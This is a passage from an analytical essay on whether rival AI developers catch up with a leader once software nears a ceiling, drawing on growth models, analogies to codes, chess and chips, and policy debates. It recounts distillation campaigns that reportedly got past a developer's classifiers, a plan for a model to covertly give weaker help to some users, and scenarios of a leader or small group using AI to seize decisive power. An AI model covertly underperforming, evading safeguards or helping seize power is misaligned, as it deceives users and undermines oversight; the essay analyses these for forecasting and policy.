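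Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their cycles take. Those figures, combined with the gain from each cycle, would indicate how large the gap could become. Rising growth rates alone are much less informative, because they are compatible with several kinds of explosion, and returns over a limited period can't show which kind is under way.

### Efficiency and capability

In Forethought's model, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

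Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. With fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. As technology advances, efficiency rises at rate η and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks at rate μ. The last term, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another.

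Rapid progress in either efficiency or capability can't compensate for slow progress in the other. The tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress unless capability improves, and a company whose AI becomes more capable but no more efficient spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any AI labour.

Each condition requires a return on research above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of staff at leading AI companies. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and calculates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the research work left to humans.

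Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to support a precise estimate. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations is firmer. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

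The model has no ceiling on efficiency, and AI never quite automates every task. If both returns stay above 1, growth accelerates for ever, and the gap between a leader and a follower a fixed time behind keeps growing. This is close to what the dominance doctrine claims. But if either return is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls towards zero, and the gap in orders of magnitude closes even though software never stops improving. So a ceiling is sufficient for convergence in software but not necessary.

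The weaker condition also determines what would hold a follower back. If efficiency is the limit, the speed of research depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, so a follower with fewer chips would progress more slowly. If capability is the limit, the speed depends on the humans who do the remaining tasks, and extra chips add little, so a follower with plenty of good human researchers could keep up on much less hardware. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that a shortage of chips is the more likely handicap.

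Other estimates of r vary too widely to settle the matter. Tadepalli's collection includes 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. If r fell as Forethought assumes, progress would never accelerate under the chess estimate. It would accelerate over 21% of the headroom under the vision estimate and over 47% under the language model estimate.

### A model with two developers

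The economist Li Gan models a leader and a follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of whether countries could keep to an agreement to pause AI development. Gan asks how long a leader could pause before a rival caught up. Capability in the model runs from 0, for AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to cover this scale, but its progress speeds up so much that the second half takes only about three months.

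The follower's progress has two sources:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, as in Nelson and Phelps's model. Here δ is about 10.6%. The follower starts six months behind. If it had the same capability as the leader on the same date, its own research would run at 13% of the leader's speed, so diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first.

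With Gan's values, the equations imply that when the leader reaches 1, the follower is at about 0.35, a level the leader passed five months earlier. The lag has shrunk by a month, but the gap on the capability scale has grown elevenfold.

Gan's scale ends at a milestone rather than a ceiling on software, and computing power doubles every six months throughout. If AI could not improve past the milestone, and diffusion continued at the same rate, the follower would reach it nine or ten months after the leader. That delay would be nearly twice the lag because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes and has to rely more on its own research.

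The same thing happens if the leader stops at the beginning. With a constant speed of its own research, a, and an initial gap G, the follower needs this long to catch up:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In Gan's main case this takes about 12 months, twice the initial lag. The 12 months are an assumption, though, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the diffusion rate to match them. Followers with the same six-month lag could take very different times:

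| How the follower keeps up | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| Mostly through diffusion | 12.0 |
| Through its own research alone, at the same initial speed | 6.0 |
| Through its own research alone, with the leader's computing power | 4.4 |

A follower that depends on copying can therefore stay close behind a fast leader but take a long time to catch up if the leader stops. An observer who knew only the lag couldn't tell whether a follower depends on copying.

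Catching up with the leader is also easier than overtaking it. In Gan's model, a leader keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same capability. In the main case, the leader could do this by devoting less than 1% of its computing power to research, instead of the usual 50%. So a leader slowed by diminishing returns might stay slightly ahead for a long time.

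### How soon could this start?

These models begin when AI does all or much of AI research, and forecasters disagree about when that will be. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

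Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate on November 27, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The date at which AI research is automated affects the size of the gap as well as when it opens. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expected software to use up some of its headroom by 2030. At the rate they assumed, r falls by about 0.085 a year. If AI research were automated in 2027 instead, r would be nearly 1.5, and progress would accelerate over almost a third of the headroom. If it were automated in 2040, r would be about 0.35, and from the start each doubling would take longer than the one before.

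This is a long extrapolation from a rough estimate, and AI that is already speeding up research would use up the easy improvements sooner. But the extrapolation suggests that forecasters who expect automation soon should also expect followers to fall further behind before they catch up.

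## Did followers catch up in other technologies that neared a limit?

Engineers in other fields have already worked close to a limit. Designers of error-correcting codes nearly reached a limit that a theorem had set in advance, and latecomers did as well as the pioneers. The best chess programs would now draw almost every game if organisers let them start from even positions, though one program is still stronger than the rest. In chipmaking, each advance became so expensive that most followers gave up.

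### Error-correcting codes

A noisy radio link corrupts some of the bits that pass through it. An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can work out which ones changed. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that such codes can make communication almost perfectly reliable, but only up to a certain speed. If the noise is steady and random, the speed R in bits per second must satisfy

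R < W × log₂(1 + SNR)

Here W is the bandwidth in hertz and SNR is the signal's power divided by the noise's. When the signal has three times the noise's power, the limit is two bits per second for each hertz. A good enough code can make errors as rare as anyone likes, but only at rates below the limit.

The same formula gives the weakest signal that can carry data at a given speed, so engineers judge a code by how much more power it needs than this minimum. They measure the excess in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of two. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) reports that transmission without any code is 7.8 dB from the limit, which means it needs about six times the minimum power. For a couple of decades, most researchers tried to close this gap with algebraic codes, which aim to correct as many errors as possible in each block of data. By 1971 these codes had reached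 diminishing returns, still well short of the limit.

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima published turbo codes. Their receiver uses two simple decoders that repeatedly exchange estimates of how likely each bit is to be right. The original version needed 17% more power (0.7 dB) than the minimum set by the limit. NASA's standard code, which was about as complex to decode, needed roughly 45% more power than the turbo code.

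Robert Gallager had developed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes by the early 1960s, about 30 years before turbo codes, but they needed too much computation for the machines of the time, and other researchers largely forgot them. Shortly after turbo codes appeared, David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered how well LDPC codes performed. By 2006 researchers had designed one whose theoretical performance was 0.0045 dB from Shannon's limit, a difference of 0.1% in power. A related code came within 0.04 dB, or about 1%, in simulations with blocks of ten million bits. On long blocks, the best LDPC codes clearly outperformed turbo codes.

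The inventors of turbo codes kept no lasting technical advantage. They had published their method, and anyone with a computer could test a new code by simulation. Berrou had a patent on turbo codes, but it didn't stop anyone from using LDPC codes. No one could pull far ahead either, because the original turbo code was already within 0.7 dB of the limit.

Researchers also found many routes to the limit. Costello and Forney describe a very simple family of codes from 1998 that came within about 1.5 dB of it, closer than anything before turbo codes. Erdal Arıkan later invented polar codes, which provably reach the limit on a broad class of channels. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) lists them among the field's main advances. If AI software has as many routes to its limit, a leader could not keep followers from catching up by hiding one of them. But the coding researchers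 of 1971 were stuck for two decades at a limit of their own approach, much like the researchers who could not get the exponent of matrix multiplication below 2.37.

### Chess engines

Chess has a limit too, because no program can do better than perfect play. Nobody has proved what result perfect play leads to, but players have long believed it is a draw. If so, two near-perfect programs will draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, even if one is stronger.

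The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with the Superfinal, a 100-game match between the two best programs. The open-source program Stockfish has won it every season since 2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* gives the results of all its winning matches, and the table below shows some of them. The last column converts each score into a difference in Elo, the standard chess rating system.

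| Superfinal | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses | Implied Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| July–October 2019 | 14 | 81 | 5 | 31 |
| 2020–21 | 14 | 78 | 8 | 21 |
| August–October 2023 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
| June–September 2025 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| January–April 2026 | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

A lead of 63 Elo points corresponds to scoring 59% of the available points. The fall in the number of draws is more likely due to the organisers changing the openings than to the programs growing further apart, because Stockfish also loses more often than it did in 2019 and has certainly not become weaker.

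The programs start from openings that people choose for them. A specialist, Jeroen Noomen, selected the openings and left the programs almost no freedom to vary them, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) on My TCEC Experience, a blog that follows the championship. The programs play each opening twice, swapping sides. Organisers prefer openings that put one side in trouble, because a match of nearly 100 draws would give very little evidence of which program was better.

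The choice of starting position can change the margin between the same two programs, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, from an even position, the stronger program loses 1% of its games and the weaker one loses 2%. Over 100 games, the expected score is 50.5 to 49.5. Now suppose that every opening gives one side a bad position, from which the stronger program loses 40% of its games and the weaker one 60%. If each plays the bad side 50 times and never loses from the good side, the expected score is 55 to 45, a margin ten times as large.

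Openings can also be too unbalanced. If the side favored by the opening always won, each program would win one game of every pair and the match would again end in a tie. Winning from both sides is already hard. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (My TCEC Experience, 2025) reports that in the 2025 match Stockfish won both games of one pair after its opponent, Leela, ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. The Elo differences in the table therefore depend partly on the openings, and comparing them across years is risky.

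Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult programs, has moved further towards equality. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a veteran player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses, finishing three points ahead of the field. In the final that ended in 2025, ten players shared the title. Another final, which began in 2022 and used shuffled starting positions, needed an extra tie-break. The organisers chose to favour the lower-rated player, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

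Those ten champions may have been equally good, or the game may have hidden the differences between them. AI tests have the same problem. If a leader and a follower both answer 99% of questions correctly, the follower may have caught up, or the test may be too easy to show the gap. Harder questions can reveal a remaining gap, as unbalanced openings do in the game. Without them, a government could wrongly conclude from a saturated test that a rival had lost its lead.

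New chess programs have risen very quickly. My TCEC Experience (2025) describes how Integral started in the entrance league and finished third in the top division in its first season. In 2026 another newcomer, Reckless, took Leela's place in the final, but Stockfish won again, even though anyone can read its code. Publishing its methods has helped others approach it, but Stockfish has kept its lead, perhaps because a leader can copy too. In 2020 it adopted a type of neural network that programmers had first used for shogi, or Japanese chess.

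### Advanced chips

Chipmakers improve their products mainly by fitting more transistors into the same area. Each new generation of manufacturing needs new equipment and usually a new factory. The WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* (2023) puts the cost of a leading factory at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s.

Most chipmakers stopped trying to keep up. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–03 and four by 2014–16: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. Another count, cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Wars Begin* (2021), starts with 18 companies in 2001. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped work on its next generation, 7nm, and so did Taiwan's UMC. Both kept making older kinds of chip. By 2024, TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced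 chips, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026).

Followers can drop out like this long before the leader reaches a physical limit. Suppose each new generation of chips earns the industry $40 billion before development and factory costs, split equally among the companies making it. If those costs are $5 billion per company, the market can support eight companies. If they double with every generation, it can support four companies in the next, then two, then one. The generation after that would cost even a single company $80 billion, so nobody would make it, even if physics allowed it.

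Thompson and Spanuth report that the combined cost of a factory and its manufacturing process rose by 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5% a year in real terms. At those rates, the number of equal-sized companies the market can support halves about every nine years. The 25 companies of 2002–03 would have fallen to about ten by 2015, but only four were left. By this crude calculation, rising costs explain roughly half of the annual percentage decline.

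The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), an advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, blames business practices instead of economies of scale. It points out that advanced memory chips cost about as much to make, yet the memory market is intensely competitive. Mergers and management mistakes probably mattered. But the comparison with memory has limits, because Epoch AI names only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

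In chip manufacturing, TSMC caught up with Intel at the leading edge. TSMC began in 1987 by reproducing older technology for companies that had no factories. Intel introduced a new three-dimensional transistor in 2011, three years before TSMC and TSMC's direct competitors did. But two generations later, Intel's new process ran more than two years late, and TSMC shipped an equivalent one first, in 2018. TSMC could afford to develop it partly because it pooled orders from many chip designers.

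Chinese chipmakers have had a harder time. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, quotes the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson as saying that they were two generations behind ten years earlier and five years earlier, and still are. Meanwhile the industry slowed from a new generation every 18 months to one every 30 months or more. Two generations used to mean three years and now mean about five, which is also ITIF's estimate of how far China's SMIC trails TSMC. The slowdown therefore lengthened the lag in years without narrowing the gap in generations. If Chinese chipmakers had repeated the leader's path at a fixed delay, that gap would have narrowed as the leader slowed. They didn't catch up partly because American export controls kept SMIC from freely buying the most advanced equipment.

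Slower progress at the frontier might still help followers eventually. Communications of the ACM raised this possibility after GlobalFoundries withdrew, noting that Chinese companies were already catching up in older kinds of chip. Governments may also pay for factories that no investor would fund. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* asks whether ambitious countries will treat advanced chipmaking as a necessity regardless of the economics, and China's policy suggests that it will.

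### Which of these does AI software resemble?

Three cases prove little, because they are not a random sample and none of them had a feedback loop as strong as the one forecasters expect from AI. For example, a better error-correcting code does not help anyone invent the next one. The inventors of turbo codes also could not have used their lead to stop other people's research. The cases are more useful for showing which conditions help followers than for estimating how likely AI developers are to converge.

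| Condition | Codes | Chess engines | Advanced chips | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | Yes | Yes | No | For algorithms, but using them may require a new training run |
| The leader publishes its methods | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Partly |
| The last steps are cheap | Fairly | Fairly | No | Unknown |
| Everyone faces the same limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few can afford to approach it | Only with equal hardware, data and paradigm |
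| Followers caught up | Yes | With the runner-up | A few did, and most dropped out | Not yet |

An AI algorithm is information, so a follower that learns it can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Chipmaking methods are much harder to copy. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that companies keep most of their research proprietary and that making one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps. A follower with perfect instructions would still have to pay for a factory.

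The software ceiling makes AI look more like codes than like chips in one respect. The ceiling applies to fixed hardware, so software can improve without making training runs more expensive, whereas every generation of chips has needed a more expensive factory. A follower that already had the leader's methods and similar hardware could use the last improvement about as cheaply as the first.

Finding the last improvements probably costs much more, because returns diminish and the experiments need to be large. A follower that had to rediscover everything would face the same rising costs as the leader, perhaps with fewer chips. More money might not quickly solve the chip shortage. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on how fast companies could add computing power. AI developers could then drop out one by one,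 as chipmakers did, while software could still improve by orders of magnitude.

But rising research costs would strain the leader too. A company that had to spend ten times as much on each doubling might stop well below the ceiling, unless each doubling was worth ten times as much to its customers or its government. Followers would then only have to reach that point to catch up. TSMC has kept advancing because demand for better chips, now largely from AI companies, has been high enough to pay for each new factory.

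## Can followers reach the same ceiling if the leader keeps its methods secret?

A follower can reach the leader's ceiling by copying the leader's methods or by rediscovering them. Copying takes fewer resources, but the leader can obstruct it. Secrecy can't prevent rediscovery, which only requires researchers (human or AI), chips and time.

A follower using the leader's methods is always somewhat out of date while the leader is still improving. Once the leader has stopped improving, a method copied two years late is still the best there is. The follower also has time to rediscover whatever it can't copy.

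Reaching the ceiling without the leader's methods could take a follower years. By the earlier calculation from Forethought's model, a follower with a seventh of the leader's hardware does research about 3.2 times more slowly at any given level of software. If the leader gets most of the way to the ceiling in two years, a follower that starts six months later and copies nothing needs 6.4 years to get as far, so it arrives almost five years after the leader. If copying spares it half the work, it arrives 1.7 years after the leader.

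### Leaks at human speed

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that leaks would not keep up with automated research. The essay assumes that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo was responding to the common view that no project could get far ahead in such a world, because methods would spread through trade and theft. He expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, since people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. If a secret takes a year to get out, a leader moving 100 times as fast as normal will by then have made a century of ordinary progress.

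The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. England was less successful at keeping its early industrial technology in the country, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak far less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. The project could survive for perhaps five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. It could also sell access to its AI without revealing how the AI works, as search companies do with their algorithms.

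Kokotajlo has since added that leaks would fall sharply once AI replaced a company's staff, because hardly any humans would know anything worth stealing and a human spy couldn't join an AI workforce. A developer with better AI than its rivals should also be harder to hack.

This is plausible for ideas in researchers' heads, but a thief could also take a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biological capabilities of its Claude Mythos 5 model, for instance by stealing the weights. A theft matters more once the leader has stopped improving, because the stolen model is then as good as anything the leader has, whereas one stolen during rapid progress is soon obsolete. If the chance of a successful theft were 20% each year (an invented figure), the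 chance of at least one in five years would be 67%.

### Two cars in a strong wind

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the 2019 argument. The mistake was confusing the gap (the number of ideas that only the leader has) with the lag (the time its rivals would need to catch up).

When two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every developer keeps all its ideas to itself, the capability gap between a leader and an otherwise identical follower grows, but the time lag stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, which helps both developers, the capability gap still grows slightly, but the time lag shrinks dramatically.

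Suppose public research produces 90 ideas a year, the leader adds 10 of its own and the follower adds 9. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead, or about a year. The result after one year depends on which research AI speeds up:

| What becomes ten times faster | Leader's lead in ideas | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 | 12 months |
| All research | 110 | 6 weeks |
| Only the leader's own research | 191 | 23 months |

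The wind therefore helps the follower only if public research speeds up too. Kokotajlo assumed in his correction that it would, but a company that automates its own research and publishes none of it is closer to the case in the last row, where more than half of the leader's new ideas are private, compared with a tenth before. Kokotajlo still thought a company could get dangerously far ahead if about 30% of the important research happened inside it.

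Even in the last row, the follower would match the leader within two years if the leader stopped. Public research would continue, and much of it would probably repeat discoveries the leader had already made.

### Does copying speed up too?

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) considers how technology would spread between countries once AI could do most work. Kokotajlo objected that technology would spread at human speed, and the two debated this.

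Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. Someone copying a technology starts with clues, such as a product to take apart or a public demonstration. If AI makes it 100 times faster to design something from scratch, it's hard to see why designing it from clues would speed up less.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind human engineers trying to understand a product designed by superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed the engineers would have capable AI of their own. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the follower's AI were about as good as the leader's.

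Copying the leader's methods would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, which Kokotajlo used as a guide, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times as fast as normal. Davidson estimated the gap at about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which might be like having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. Davidson conceded that copying could then be too slow, and Kokotajlo pointed out that whatever the follower managed to copy would probably be obsolete.

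Both problems go away when the leader stops improving. Davidson expects followers to have roughly equal AI once the software explosion ends. That would let them copy quickly, and what they copied would stay current. Kokotajlo accepts that followers might then nearly catch up given many years, but doubts the leader's industrial growth would leave them that much time.

The two agree that AI would reduce spying and hacking, but Davidson suspects that these account for only a small part of how AI methods spread. Selling a product and publishing about it may reveal more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure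 program, but within seven months it had built a version that scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

These cases fall between copying and rediscovery. The followers had to work out most of the details, but they knew that the result was possible and roughly where to look. If a leader kept its best AI entirely hidden, its followers would lack even that knowledge.

### Using the leader's own AI

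A follower may not need the leader's methods if it can use the leader's AI. The economist Parker Whitfill gives an example in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks whether anyone has explained how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

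OpenAI's simplest option would be to keep GPT-8 to itself. It could still sell weaker general models, powerful but narrow models, or products that its AI had made. Alternatively, it could limit how much outsiders use GPT-8, which would be effective if automated research needs a lot of computation. But refusing customers is costly when a close competitor would serve them, so these measures would work best for a developer well ahead of its rivals.

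Anthropic has tried several of these measures. It announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the general public until June, partly because they were so good at getting around cyber defences. The version it released, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers (programs that screen requests) to detect attempts to distil the model or build leading language models. Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the classifiers also hinder people who ignore the ban.

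Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help with this kind of work without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now openly go to a weaker model, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison also quotes, objected more fundamentally that Anthropic was using the best model for its own frontier research while denying that use to everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. He proposed instead that the leader be barred from using its best model for such research and that everyone else be allowed to.

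Followers can also train their models on the answers of the leader's AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when a new Claude model came out during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By October, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology think tank SCSP, put the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges, including some attributed to Alibaba. The counts come from Anthropic, and outsiders have not verified them.

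In June, Shen's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (2026) reported that experts expected the restrictions on Fable 5 to hinder Chinese developers. Yet the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on data from Fable 5 despite the restrictions, according to a September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, less than six weeks after Fable 5. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it seemed to narrow the US lead, which the US government's testing centre had put at about eight months in April.

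This is good evidence that copying doesn't always happen at human speed, but weaker evidence about how much copying helps. SCSP gives Kimi K3 158 on Epoch's capability index, against 163 for Fable 5, but cautions that the effect of distillation can't be separated from Chinese engineers' own progress using such scores.

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defences have since cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but the remainder may still be enough for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and a cut of that size would leave 1 billion to 10 billion. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its R1 reasoning model into smaller ones. However, those tokens came from DeepSeek's own model and included its full reasoning, whereas a leader can hide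 its model's reasoning from distillers.

### Making up for fewer chips

In the same April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could still compete. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch considered whether poorer developers could compensate by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. These approaches can close the gap only if they help poorer developers more than richer ones.

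Having fewer chips probably doesn't give followers an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage does push developers to be efficient and try risky ideas, and DeepSeek has produced some notable ideas. But most of a developer's computing power goes on experiments, so richer developers can test more ideas. They also pay better, with OpenAI and Anthropic offering junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips.

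Replication helps followers, but the leader can copy too, especially from followers that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to improve further. Epoch also found that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were easy.

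Epoch thought training on a rival's outputs was the most promising of the three, and guessed that it might make a developer's computation go several times further. The benefit depends on the skill and on the size of the student. These are the scores of DeepSeek's R1 and some of the smaller models distilled from it on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
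|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model scores nearly as high as R1 in mathematics but almost a third lower in science. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests without being as good in general. That could be one reason why *How far behind are open models?* found that open models look closer to the best closed ones on public tests than on private ones. Imitation alone probably can't teach a model to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

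Epoch AI concluded that the three methods together probably can't make up for having a tenth of the computation, though it didn't rule this out. It added that leaders will increasingly be able to use more of the best AI for their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stays the same.

That conclusion applies to keeping up with a leader that is still improving. If software stopped at a ceiling, a three-month training run would delay the follower once, rather than with every new model. A follower with a tenth of the chips could also do as much experimental computation in ten years as the leader did in one, if someone kept paying for it, though it would still have a tenth of the hardware. Epoch's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect followers to lag, but a much weaker reason to think they could never have equally good software.

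### A different path to a different ceiling

Followers may end up at a different ceiling from the leader's if its methods stay secret and progress stalls before software reaches the hardware's limit.

A follower with few chips is at particular risk of stalling at a lower level than the leader. If the leader's most important method works well only at large scale, the follower might try it in a small experiment and discard it. Both developers could then stop improving while the follower was still behind. If the leader's products were clearly better than the difference in hardware could explain, the follower would at least have a reason to keep looking. The leader would have no such sign that anything better existed, because nobody would be ahead of it.

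A follower might also reach a higher ceiling than the leader's. Suppose five followers each have an independent 10% chance of finding a type of AI with a higher ceiling. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If four of them copy the leader instead, it falls to 10%. Copying would bring those four to the leader's ceiling sooner, but not past it. Strict secrecy is therefore risky for the leader, because it slows rivals down but also forces them to explore other types of AI.

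A follower that found the better path would need to keep it secret to stay ahead. In Kokotajlo's 2019 model, every project can use all public ideas as well as its own private ones, so the leader benefits from whatever its rivals publish. If the follower released its weights or described its method, a leader with ten times the chips could adopt the new approach and soon be ahead again.

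## Can a leader make its advantage permanent before followers arrive?

A leader can make its software advantage permanent only by using it to gain something that followers can't copy or rediscover, and it has to do so while the software gap is still large. If it takes longer, followers arrive while there is still plenty left to compete for.

Physical assets can help a leader keep its advantage because only one side can use a given factory, chip or power station at a time, whereas both can use the same algorithm. A country with much better AI might therefore build factories and robots until its economy was larger than all others combined, secure most of the world's chips, or claim resources in space. It might also disarm its rivals. A company or small group might use its AI to take control of a government. That could take months, while outbuilding the rest of the world could take years.

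### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If they all grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But AI and robots that could do all human work would let a country turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded, so the largest economy would grow fastest.

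Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting level and k is a constant. An economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and the rest, who trade with each other, have 40%. By the time the smaller group has doubled its output, the larger has quadrupled its own and produces 75% of the total. Its share passes 99% once it has grown about 200-fold, if it doesn't run into physical limits first.

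A country acting alone needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25%. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the leading country past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

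No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That wouldn't change any country's share of world output, and an economy doubling every year would recover in about 19 months. A leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

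Davidson finds diffusion a much more serious objection. The leading country would have abundant AI, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, for instance by showing German workers how to make robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make both Americans and foreigners poorer.

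Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group of allies might make that effort against authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power and was using obedient AI to run the government might also make such an effort.

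Allies might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the remaining 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its own regions from breaking away, or allies with a strong shared ideology.

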